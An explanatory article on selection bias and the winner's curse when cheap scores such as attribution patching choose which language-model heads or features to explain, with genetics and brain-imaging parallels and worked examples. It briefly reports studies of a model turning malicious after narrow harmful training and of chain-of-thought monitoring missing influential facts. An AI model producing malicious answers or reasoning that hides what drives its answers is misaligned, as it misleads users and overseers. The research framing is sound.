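# Selection bias when cheap screens choose which model components to explain

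## How components are screened and then explained

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts responsible for it. A large language model has about a thousand parts on a coarse count and millions on a fine one, far too many to study one at a time. So researchers usually give every part a score that takes little compute, then try to explain the few that score highest. The scoring step is called the screen, and the parts that pass it are called winners.

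But the scores are noisy, so a part can score high either because the model relies on it or because the sample of prompts happened to raise its score. Selecting only high-scoring parts includes both kinds, and statisticians call the resulting distortion selection bias. Geneticists encountered it on a large scale when they began scanning whole genomes for variants linked to disease. They responded by repeating their measurements in new people, shrinking the effects they reported and controlling the share of false discoveries. Much of this practice can be tried on language models.

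### Heads, neurons and features

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. Each layer adds to that vector. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes two kinds of addition. The first comes from attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, reads information from those positions, and writes it to the current one. The second comes from a feed-forward block, which is made up of neurons and handles each token separately. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the vector with a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed direction to the vector in proportion to that number.

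Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to explain. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction is an SAE feature, and researchers hope each one stands for a single concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, calls the features only "potentially interpretable", and that caution seems right. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found SAE features no better than plain neurons for locating concepts. A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out some behaviour, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made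 of neurons can be as small as circuits made of features.

A component is any part of a model that can be scored on its own: a head, a neuron, a feature, or an edge (the connection through which one part's output reaches another). The choice of component type affects selection bias mainly through the number of candidates it creates. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total, while an SAE can have millions of features.

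### What an intervention measures and what it costs

The direct way to learn whether a component matters is to change it and observe the output. In activation patching, the researcher uses two prompts that differ in one respect. In one task from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, the model must finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". A second prompt has different names and therefore a different right answer. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then runs it on the first again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second. If the model's preference for "Mary" falls, that component carried some of the information. Researchers usually measure this preference as the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers (logits are the raw scores that the model converts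 into probabilities), but they can also use the log-probability of the right answer.

Ablation doesn't need the second prompt. The researcher sets the activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. Using zero is simpler, but Arora and colleagues point out that it may put the model into states it never reaches in normal use.

Either way, the result is one number per component per prompt, and it varies across prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore define the target as an average. If S(x, x′) is the effect of patching a component on prompt x with its value from prompt x′, the target is μ = E[S(x, x′)], the mean over all the prompt pairs that the claim is about. This mean is the component's true effect, which a study can only estimate, using the mean over the prompts in its sample.

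Exact patching takes a lot of compute because every component needs its own intervention on every prompt (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*). With 100 prompts, patching 1,024 heads takes 102,400 runs, and patching two million SAE features takes 200 million.

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate based on gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two activations gives the estimated effect, ∇M · (a′ − a), where M is the output measure and a and a′ are the activations on the two prompts. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component. By the count in *AtP* (2024), scoring all components on a prompt pair takes two forward passes and one backward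 pass, so 100 pairs take 200 forward and 100 backward passes, however many components there are. The estimate is less accurate than direct patching because it treats the output as changing linearly with the activation, which is wrong for some components. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), researchers search broadly with approximations that take little compute and reserve direct interventions for a short list.

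### From a ranking to an explanation

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, describe the typical circuit search as two stages, scoring all components and then selecting a subset. Researchers who also want to explain the components rank them, keep the top k, intervene on each, look at the texts on which the remaining components are most active, and write down what each one seems to do.

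In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI screened model features and then explained the few that remained. They wanted to know why GPT-4o, after training on bad advice in one narrow domain, gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. They scored 2.1 million SAE features by how much each one's average activation on 44 test prompts rose after the harmful training, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original model with each of these by adding the feature's direction to the activations, and kept the 10 that produced the most misaligned answers without making more than a tenth of the answers incoherent. They read the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and named the features, only after this second screen. They called the feature with the strongest control over the behaviour the "toxic persona" feature.

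This pipeline selects features twice, using the same 44 prompts for ranking and steering, so a feature that happens to suit those prompts has an advantage both times. But steering is a different measurement from activation, and the ten features also worked across several misaligned models, so they are unlikely to be flukes. The size of their effects on new prompts is less certain. By contrast, Arora and colleagues computed scores on 300 prompt pairs, took the k components with the highest scores, and evaluated the resulting circuit on 40 held-out pairs.

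Some screens are more informal. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an Anthropic tool for inspecting attention heads. Typically, a researcher picks a head that is extreme on some metric, browses texts to see where it attends, and works out why. They warn that a head's behaviour on broad text rarely matches what one would infer from a narrow task. One head, which researchers had earlier picked out for measuring the width of a line of text, also attended between the two tokens of years such as 1776 and between the pieces of long words.

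### A three-step recipe for heads

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) describes a pipeline with unusually explicit steps and reports enough detail to show where its screen goes wrong. The pipeline mainly targets induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. After a text containing "A B" and later "A", the model should predict "B". An induction head does this by attending from the second "A" to the token that followed the first.

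The first step ranks heads without reference to any task. Xu takes a head's output at one position in each of many prompts, stacks the outputs into a matrix, and uses the participation ratio to measure how many directions they spread over. The ratio is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th squared singular value divided by the sum of them all. It is near 1 for a head whose output is the same whatever the text, and higher for a head whose output depends on content. Xu sums the ratio's excess over 1 across training checkpoints and ranks the heads by the total.

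Xu next screens heads by attention pattern. For each head, Xu divides the attention paid to the task-relevant positions by the amount they would get if attention were spread evenly. Heads with a ratio of 50 or more become candidates for the induction circuit. Finally, Xu ablates the candidates as a group and compares the damage with that from ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers, and from ablating every head in those layers.

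On a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads, Xu ablated the top six heads of the spectral ranking. Accuracy on the induction task fell from 16.1% to 0.85%, compared with 10.6% when random heads were ablated. (Xu puts the ratio of the two drops at about four, but the reported accuracies give 2.8.) Only three of the six were induction heads, and ablating any one of them lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The other three attend to the preceding token, and ablating any one of them lowered accuracy by at most one point. Someone who saw only the group result would have credited all six. The three previous-token heads are false winners under the claim "this is an induction head", but they may still contribute to induction, since Xu also found that removing whole sets of such heads from larger models destroys it.

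The spectral ranking also left heads out. In Pythia 410M, an open research model with 384 heads, eleven heads passed the attention-pattern screen, but only three of them were among the top 30 in the spectral ranking. Ablating all eleven reduced accuracy from 3.7% to zero, while ablating the top six in the ranking left it at 2.1%. Xu therefore applies the pattern screen to all heads, not just the top-ranked ones.

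Two things limit what the ablations can establish. On the 124M model, the ranking and the ablation used the same 2,000 synthetic sequences, although checks on natural text in two larger models gave results in the same direction. The random comparison can also vary widely between draws. In one test on Pythia 1B, a draw of random heads raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%, while eight further draws averaged 8.02%.

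### Standard errors, null hypotheses and p-values

A score can differ from the true effect because it is an average over a sample of prompts. The standard error measures how much that average would vary if the researcher repeated the study with a new sample. For independent prompts, it equals the standard deviation of the effect across prompts divided by the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

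Méloux and colleagues measured how much the effects of edges in GPT-2 small vary across prompts. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean effect with exact interventions, but often exceeded the mean with a gradient estimate, which takes less compute. Nikankin and colleagues scored edges on ten samples of data and found that some edges had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. This happened for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John, and 6.5% in a Qwen model on multiple-choice questions.

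A null hypothesis is a precise statement that there is nothing to find, for instance that a component's true effect is zero. If the hypothesis is true of a component, that component is called null. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value means that such a score would be surprising from a null component, but it does not give the probability that the component is null, which also depends on how many null components were screened.

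### The parallel with genome scans

In a genome-wide association study, or GWAS, geneticists read the DNA of a large group of people at hundreds of thousands or millions of positions where people commonly differ. At each position, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. The geneticists also record a trait, such as height or whether the person has diabetes. They estimate, separately for each variant, how much the trait changes on average with each extra copy, and calculate a p-value for each estimate. A million tests produce many small p-values by chance, so geneticists conventionally keep only the variants with p-values below 5 in 100 million. Researchers then estimate the effects of these variants again in a second group of people, called a follow-up cohort. Ideally, slow laboratory work to find out what a variant does comes after that.

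| Genome-wide association study | Interpretability study |
|---|---|
| Genetic variant | Component |
| Trait | Behaviour of the model |
| People | Prompts |
| Genome scan | Screen |
| Follow-up cohort | Fresh prompts |

The match with genetics is imperfect. Geneticists observe variants that people inherited, and a variant can accompany a trait without causing it. Patching is an intervention, so any true nonzero effect is causal, at least for that intervention on those prompts. Prompts are also much easier to obtain than human participants. Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 sentences for the Mary-and-John task alone. But sentences built from a few templates resemble one another much more than people do, so they provide less independent evidence than 40,000 people would.

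### A constructed example with 1,024 heads

This example uses invented numbers so that each head's true effect is known. A researcher screens 1,024 heads on 100 prompts. A head's score is the average drop, in nats, in the log-probability of the right answer when the researcher patches that head. A drop of 0.20 nats lowers the probability by about 18%. The effect has a standard deviation of 0.7 nats across single prompts, so the standard error of a score is 0.7/√100 = 0.07. The true effect is zero for 1,000 of the heads. The true effects of the other 24 come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, so about half of them help the behaviour and half work against it. The researcher studies every head that scores above 0.20.

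The proportion of working heads, 2.3%, is realistic for a narrow skill, since Xu found induction circuits of 3 heads out of 128 in Pythia 1B and 11 out of 384 in Pythia 410M. The noise is on the high side. Its standard deviation of 0.7 is 3.5 times a typical working head's effect, while Méloux and colleagues often saw a ratio of one half with exact interventions. A study with steadier scores or more prompts would have the same problem to a lesser degree. The example also simplifies by assuming that the noise is normal and independent between heads, and that so many effects are exactly zero.

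Selection produces false winners. A null head has a probability of 0.0021 of scoring above 0.20, which is 2.86 standard errors above zero. About two of the 1,000 null heads will therefore pass, along with about four of the 24 working heads. Roughly one winner in three does nothing, even though every winner has a p-value of 0.0021 or less.

The second error is inflation, known as the winner's curse. A head is more likely to pass when noise has raised its score than when noise has lowered it, so the scores of heads that pass exceed their true effects on average. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments that compare many treatments, cites a 2007 article by the geneticists Sebastian Zöllner and Jonathan Pritchard for this effect.

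The third error is missing components that have a real effect. It is the hardest to notice because nobody studies the heads that failed the screen. A head with a true effect of 0.15 passes the 0.20 cut-off only if noise adds at least 0.05, which happens about one time in four. More prompts help only if the cut-off is lowered along with the standard error. With 400 prompts the standard error is 0.035, and this head would pass only about 8% of the time if the cut-off stayed at 0.20. With a cut-off of 0.10 it would pass about 92% of the time, and still only about two null heads would pass. Lowering the cut-off without adding prompts also lets some missed heads pass, but it lets in more null heads. With 100 prompts and a cut-off of 0.14, the head with an effect of 0.15 would pass slightly more than half the time, and about 23 null heads would pass instead of two. More prompts would not have helped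 with the eight induction heads that Xu's spectral ranking left out of its top 30, because that ranking measures something other than the effect on induction.

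## Why the top scorers look stronger than they are

Selection causes the winner's curse. In the constructed example, the winners' scores are too high on average, but the errors across all 1,024 heads average close to zero, and the score of a head that the researcher had picked in advance would be unbiased.

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. *Bias reduced estimators and confidence intervals for odds ratios*, a genetics paper, traces it to a 1971 article by Capen and colleagues, who studied oil companies bidding for drilling rights. No bidder knows how much oil a site holds. The highest bid usually comes from a company that overestimated the amount, so the winner tends to overpay.

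How much the top scores are inflated depends partly on how researchers select components. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) distinguishes the bias from ranking many candidates and taking the top ones from the bias from keeping every candidate above a threshold. Interpretability researchers use both methods, and the bias is calculated differently for each.

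### The highest of 1,000 noise scores

Suppose that none of 1,000 heads has any effect. Each score is then pure noise, with a mean of zero and a standard error of 0.07 nats. The probability that one score stays below x standard errors is Φ(x), the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of x. If the scores are independent, the probability that all 1,000 stay below x is Φ(x)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is practically zero at x = 2, 26% at x = 3 and 97% at x = 4, so the highest score almost always lies between 2 and 4 standard errors. For n heads, its expected value is

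E[max] = ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the height of the bell curve. For n = 1,000 the integral comes to 3.24 standard errors, or 0.23 nats. That is a drop of about a fifth in the probability of the right answer, from a head that does nothing. On its own, such a score would have a p-value of about 0.0006. As the best of 1,000 it is simply what one should expect.

Even the tenth-highest of the 1,000 noise scores is expected to be about 2.3 standard errors, or 0.16 nats. A rule that keeps the top ten always returns ten heads, and here all ten would appear to matter. Researchers who also care about heads that work against a behaviour rank by absolute value, which raises the expected maximum slightly, to about 3.4 standard errors.

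The highest score from noise alone rises slowly with the number of components, from 2.51 standard errors for 100 components to 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million. Going from a thousand heads to a million SAE features with the same noise would raise it from 0.23 to 0.34 nats, and using 2.25 times as many prompts would bring it back to 0.23. All the scores come from the same prompts, so the errors of different components are correlated, which usually makes the maximum lower than the formula gives. The maximum is higher if the noise produces extreme values more often than a bell curve would.

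### The average score of a head that passes

Real effects get inflated as well. Let μ be a head's true effect, s the standard error of its score and c the cut-off. Before selection, the score follows a bell curve centred on μ. Selection removes everything to the left of c, and what remains is a left-truncated normal distribution, which Garner derived for genome scans, as Forde and colleagues recount. Its mean is

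E[score | score > c] = μ + s · φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − μ)/s.

Here a is how many standard errors the cut-off lies above the true effect, and 1 − Φ(a) is the probability of passing. The part of the formula after μ is the inflation.

Suppose a head has a true effect of 0.10 nats and the cut-off is 0.20, as in the example. Then a = 0.10/0.07 = 1.43, the height of the curve there is 0.144, and the probability of passing is 0.077. The ratio of the height to the probability is 1.88, which multiplied by 0.07 gives an inflation of 0.13 nats. When this head passes, its average score is therefore 0.23 nats, more than twice its true effect.

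| True effect (nats) | Probability of passing | Average score if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 8% | 0.23 |
| 0.15 | 24% | 0.24 |
| 0.20 | 50% | 0.26 |
| 0.30 | 92% | 0.31 |
| 0.40 | 99.8% | 0.40 |

Heads with true effects anywhere from 0 to 0.15 nats get nearly the same average score. A selected head just above the cut-off could have any true effect in that range, so its score is almost useless as a measure of effect size. At 0.40, the score is roughly accurate.

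In the example, the six or so winners have an average score of 0.28 nats and an average true effect of 0.18. About three-quarters of that gap comes from the two null heads. The four working heads have an average score of 0.31 and an average true effect of 0.28, so their scores are only fairly mildly exaggerated. An average over all the winners would hide this difference between null and working heads, and a researcher with real data can't tell which winners are null.

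### What makes the inflation large or small

Using more prompts reduces both inflation and the number of missed heads, but mainly if the researcher also lowers the cut-off. With 400 prompts and the cut-off still at 0.20, a head with a true effect of 0.10 passes only 0.2% of the time, and its passing scores average 0.21. With the cut-off at 0.10, it passes half the time, and those passing scores average 0.13.

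A stricter cut-off lets through fewer false winners but exaggerates the weak real ones more. With 100 prompts, raising the cut-off from 0.20 to 0.25 reduces the expected number of null winners from about two to about 0.2. But when the head with a true effect of 0.10 passes the higher cut-off, its measured effect averages 0.275. *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases* describes the same pattern in genetics, where the bias is worst when a study has little power (a low chance of detecting real effects) and an extreme threshold.

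Screening more components increases a head's expected inflation only if the researcher also raises the cut-off. With 1,000 candidates and a cut-off of 0.20 nats, a component with a true effect of 0.20 passes half the time, and its passing scores average 0.26. A researcher who screens a million candidates and still wants only about two components with no true effect to pass has to raise the cut-off to about 0.32. The same component then passes 4% of the time, and its passing scores average 0.35.

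Inflation is negligible when the true effect is well above the cut-off. If the effect is two standard errors above the cut-off, the inflation is less than 6% of one standard error.

Forde and colleagues simulated scans of a million genetic variants to see when overestimation is worst. They counted a selected variant as badly overestimated if its estimate exceeded its true effect by more than 1.96 standard errors. The proportion of badly overestimated variants fell when they increased the sample from 30,000 to 300,000 people, and when genes explained more of the trait. It rose when they spread the genetic influence over ten times as many variants, which makes each effect smaller. By analogy, we should expect more inflation for a behaviour that depends a little on each of hundreds of components than for one that a few heads carry out.

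These calculations assume that each score is centred on the true effect. Attribution patching breaks that assumption because the gradient can overestimate the same component's effect on nearly every prompt. The screen then favours components whose scores are inflated by approximation error, as well as those inflated by the chance choice of prompts. Recomputing the gradient on fresh prompts repeats the approximation error.

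*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work, in a setting where no assignment can beat a random one. A common method, which uses the same predictive model to choose the assignment and to estimate its benefit, still estimated gains of about 60%. The paper also shows that fitting separate models on separate data, one to choose and one to evaluate, doesn't reliably remove the inflation, because both models can be wrong in the same way. For attribution patching, the safeguard is to measure the top-scoring components by direct intervention, on prompts not used in the screen.

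### How geneticists ran into it

Plant and animal breeders encountered the winner's curse before genome-wide association studies existed. They measured a trait in the offspring of a cross and looked for stretches of the genome that accounted for the differences. *Theoretical basis of the Beavis effect* describes a simulation by William Beavis that shows effects can be inflated even without false discoveries. He looked only at stretches that the analysis had identified correctly. The analysis greatly overestimated their effects with 100 offspring, slightly overestimated them with 500, and was close to right with 1,000.

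Göring and colleagues raised the problem for genome-wide scans in 2001. They advised estimating effects in a sample that had not been used to find them. According to Forde and colleagues, Göring's group thought that "attempts at bias correction give unsatisfactory results". Later geneticists nevertheless developed several corrections that need no second sample.

Many reported genetic associations have not held up in later studies. *Genetics in psychiatry* describes a 2002 survey by Hirschhorn and colleagues of 600 positive reports. Of the 166 associations that researchers had studied at least three times, only six replicated in three-quarters or more of the follow-up studies. A second analysis, of 301 studies covering 25 associations, pooled the follow-up data and found support for eight of them. The effects were small. Two variants linked to schizophrenia had odds ratios of 1.12 and 1.07,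 where 1 means no association. Some of the failures to replicate were probably real effects that were weaker than first reported and that the follow-up studies were too small to detect.

Zöllner and Pritchard, in *Overcoming the winner's curse*, explained that an inflated estimate leads researchers to plan too small a replication, which then fails. The same thing can happen with heads. Suppose a head scores 0.23 nats, and a researcher plans a follow-up with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level, which takes 73 fresh prompts. If the true effect is 0.10 nats, those 73 prompts will detect it only 23% of the time, so the researcher would most likely drop a head with a real effect. An 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect would take 385 prompts.

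Gelman (2023), in *A chain as strong as its strongest link*, describes a cycle of exaggerated estimates in education and policy research, where published effects are often too large by a factor of two or more. Researchers who trust these estimates design studies that they believe have 80% power but that may have closer to 6%. The few such studies that reach significance then overestimate the effect again.

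*The projack*, a paper on correcting for ranking, uses the example of a scan for variants linked to psoriasis. Researchers tested 480,000 variants in about 1,350 patients and 1,400 controls, then measured ten of the strongest again in 5,000 patients and 5,000 controls. All ten odds ratios moved closer to 1. One fell from 1.36 to 1.09, which removed most of the apparent effect. The strongest variant, with an initial odds ratio of 2.78, changed comparatively little, as expected for an effect far above the cut-off.

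The winner's curse doesn't explain every failed replication. In *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, Palmer and Pe'er (2017) collected 332 genetic studies of measurable traits that had attempted replication. Most gave too little information to check. Findings from the others replicated less often than expected, even after Palmer and Pe'er allowed for the winner's curse. Part of the reason was that papers reported the largest follow-up sample used for any variant instead of the sample for each one, which overstated the statistical power of their replications.

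### Double dipping in neuroscience

Brain imaging is closer to interpretability than genetics is, because it also searches a network for the parts that respond to a task. A functional MRI scan records activity in tens of thousands of small volumes of brain. Researchers often look for the region that responds most strongly to some condition, then report how strongly it responds. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte and colleagues called it "double dipping" to use the same data for both steps. This distorts the reported effects and invalidates significance tests, unless the reported result is independent of the selection criterion.

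The practice was common. Begley reports in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer* that Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed a year of imaging papers in five leading journals and found at least one instance in 57 of 134. In 2009, Vul and colleagues made a similar criticism of social neuroscience studies that correlate brain activity with differences between people. Hardly anyone disputed the mechanism, but neuroscientists argued over which analyses it affected and how badly.

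Double dipping can also distort comparisons that were not used for selection. A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, has four conditions, A to D, and A and B have the same true activity. The analysis selects the region where activity in A exceeds activity in D, then compares A with B in that region. On the data used for selection, the difference between A and B is significant at p < 0.01. The difference disappears when the region is selected using independent data. Selecting on A minus D favours places where noise has raised A, and the same noise makes A look higher than B.

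Researchers can make this mistake when they claim that a component is specialised. Suppose a head has a true effect of 0.10 nats on each of two tasks. A researcher selects it because it scored above 0.20 on the first task, then compares that score with its score on the second. On average, the scores will be 0.23 and 0.10, so the head will appear to matter more than twice as much for the first task, even though its true effects are equal. Measuring both effects on fresh prompts would remove this bias.

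### Before and after selection in language models

In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the same heads on the texts used to select them and on other texts. They studied Qwen3 models, which can write out long reasoning before answering or skip it. Training a model with reasoning switched off made it more accurate, but also moved its internal activations towards their state when reasoning is on. To find the heads responsible, they ran the original model with one head's output replaced by the trained model's output for that head, and measured what share of the full shift this produced.

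They ranked the heads on 30 texts and measured the reported effects on the same 30, which is double dipping. They then remeasured the top ten heads of each model on 60 texts not used in the ranking.

| Model | Heads patched | Top head, 30 selection texts | Same head, 60 held-out texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 864 | 44% | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | 864 | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 336 | 54% | 56% |

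The top five heads show no sign of inflation. On held-out texts, their effects changed by at most 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 percentage points in the three models, and their order stayed the same. Changes this small suggest a standard error of around one point. If so, the best of 864 heads with no real effect would reach only about 3%, and a head at 44% is far above the range where selection matters. The measurements were probably this steady because Zhu and colleagues patched each head directly instead of using a gradient estimate, and averaged over as many as 2,048 tokens per text. But the held-out texts were answers to problems from the same mathematics competition, so the check can't show whether the heads matter as much on other material.

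Another result in the same paper is more exposed to selection bias. Zhu and colleagues multiplied the weight changes from training by various factors and tested 14 settings on the same 90 competition problems. The best setting reached an accuracy of 72%, against 74% for the original model with reasoning on. They acknowledge that they selected the 72% because it was the highest score. With two answers per problem, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly three points, so the best of 14 is probably somewhat too high. This weakens their claim that the scaled model comes close to the reasoning mode, but slightly strengthens their claim that it never does better.

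Selection can also push a reported figure down. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, studied whether a model's written reasoning mentions the facts that influence its answer. In one task the model diagnoses thyroid disease, and the effect of a fact, such as the patient's sex, is how much removing it from the prompt changes how often the model is right. They kept only patient-fact pairs with an estimated effect above 8 percentage points. Their score for these pairs is the share of correct answers whose reasoning used the fact, divided by the minimum share that the fact must have influenced.

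The effect is in the denominator of that score. Filtering on an estimate inflates it, which makes the score too low and the model's reasoning look less informative than it is. Bürger and colleagues call this a winner's curse and measured it in simulations where they knew the true values. The downward bias was large for effects near the threshold. The truncated-normal formula helps explain why. With 1,000 sampled answers in each condition, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so when a true effect of exactly 8 points passes the filter, its estimate averages 9.8. Forde and colleagues describe the same downward bias in a genetics method that estimates how one trait influences another. If geneticists choose variants for their effect on the first trait and estimate that effect from the same data, the estimated influence is too small.

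Sample size also determines how many facts with no effect pass the filter. With 100 answers per condition, a fact with no effect could pass up to 14% of the time, compared with at most 0.018% with 1,000. Some bias remains near the threshold even with 1,000 answers, so Bürger and colleagues drew two separate batches of that size, one to choose the combinations and one to calculate the score.

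## Choosing a cheap score and measuring its errors

Separate batches of data deal with sampling noise, but the scores from a gradient screen also contain approximation error. Such a score can be written as

score = μ + b + ε,

where μ is the true effect, ε is the sampling noise and b is the approximation error, meaning the average gap between the gradient estimate and direct patching. More prompts shrink only ε, while selection favours components for which either error is positive.

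Suppose the approximation errors in the 1,024-head example have a standard deviation of 0.07 nats across heads, the same as the noise. About 22 null heads then score above 0.20, instead of two. Their average score is 0.24 nats, half from noise and half from approximation error. If the researcher repeats the gradient screen on new prompts, these heads will average 0.12 and look like heads with real effects that were somewhat exaggerated the first time. Direct patching would measure their average effect as about zero. Even with 10,000 prompts, about two null heads would score above 0.20 from approximation error alone.

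Approximation errors persist across prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that a component's error in GPT-2 on one set of prompts strongly predicted its error on another, and that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. In two Qwen models, the errors that remained after they averaged the scores of all heads over 100 prompts mostly had the same sign. An error that all heads share moves heads across a fixed cut-off but leaves their ranking unchanged. Large errors in a few heads also change the ranking.

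Some screens take the absolute value of the estimate on each prompt before averaging, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. The resulting score doesn't measure the true effect as defined here. In the example, a null head whose effect varies by 0.7 nats around zero would get an average absolute score of 0.56 nats, however many prompts the researcher used.

### Attribution patching as a straight-line estimate

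Let M(a) be the output measure as a function of one component's activation a, and let δ = a′ − a be the change that patching makes. Direct patching measures Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a). Taylor's theorem expands the first term:

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the activation. Φ is the sum of all terms of third order and above. Subtracting M(a) and dropping the last two terms leaves ∇M · δ, the attribution patching estimate. Its error is ½ δᵀHδ + Φ, which is zero if the output is linear in the activation.

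Gradient estimates can be far off even for a simple curve. When one input to an attention head changes, the weight on that input follows the S-shaped curve M(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). If patching moves a from 4 to 0, the weight falls by 0.48, but the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.07 because the curve is almost flat at 4. If patching moves a from 0 to 4, the weight rises by the same 0.48, but the estimate is a rise of 1.00 because the curve is steepest at 0. A gradient screen would probably reject the first component and keep the second, though their effects are equally large.

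### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang estimate the missing second-order term and add it back. The correction needs only the product Hδ, not the whole Hessian, which would take too much memory to write out. They get Hδ by computing the gradient, multiplying it by δ and differentiating again, which adds one backward pass. On Pythia 410M, this raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. For larger changes, they split δ into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each one. Their bound on the remaining error falls as 1/K².

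For a move from 4 to 0 on the S-shaped curve, the correction raises the estimate from 0.07 to 0.21. With two steps, the estimate is 0.44, close to the true 0.48.

Some earlier corrections used only the curvature of the component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than this and almost uncorrelated with it, so most of the error arises in the layers after the component. The table shows their errors for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. "Names" is the task with Mary and John, and "facts" is the task of completing factual sentences.

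| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53% | 50% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 61% | 57% | 57% |
| Backward passes per head | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The correction works well on names in two of the models but barely helps on facts. On Pythia 410M, the patch changes the activations so much that a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. The approximation is also much less accurate for the most important heads than for typical ones. On factual prompts in Pythia 410M, the median relative error over all heads was about 4%, while the error for the top five was 69% of the range. Average accuracy over all components is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the top ones.

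To decide which scores to correct, Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|), the size of the second-order term relative to the estimate. Despite its name, a high value means an unreliable estimate. In their Screen-Flag-Fix workflow, the researcher scores every component by attribution patching, flags those with a high R and corrects only the flagged scores. For GPT-2 on names, correcting only components with R above 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting all of them, with 28% of the compute.

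In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th of 144 by direct patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect more than fourfold. A researcher who kept the top 20 by attribution patching would have missed it. The workflow flagged the head because its R was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

A low R is weaker evidence, because R can miss a large error. On the S-shaped curve, R is 1.9 for the move from 4 to 0, which correctly flags the estimate. But R is zero for the move from 0 to 4, because the curvature at 0 is zero, even though the estimate is twice the true effect. On Pythia 410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the components whose error exceeded half, but only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large.

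Correcting the flagged components may not be the best use of compute either. Zhang and colleagues found that one Hessian-vector product on a Qwen3 model took as long as about 15 exact patches run in batches. For a short list of flagged components, direct patching may well take less time, and it leaves no approximation error.

### Comparing cheap scores with exact ones

Before relying on an approximate score that takes little compute, a researcher can compare it with exact scores on one model. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The model's task was to complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. The approximate and exact scores had a correlation of 0.983 by value but only 0.60 by rank. The two top-20 lists shared 95% of their heads, the top-50 lists 90%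 and the top-150 lists 91%.

The correlation by value depends mainly on the few heads with large effects, and here it shows that their cheap scores were nearly proportional to their exact scores. Doubling every cheap score wouldn't change the correlation, so a high correlation doesn't show that a study's reported effect sizes are accurate.

The rank correlation gives every head equal weight. Most heads in a large model have effects close to zero on any one task, so small errors are enough to reorder them. A rank correlation of 0.60 does little harm to a study that keeps only the top 20 heads. A correlation this low matters more if the researcher removes heads in order down the whole list, or lowers the cut-off to recover missed components.

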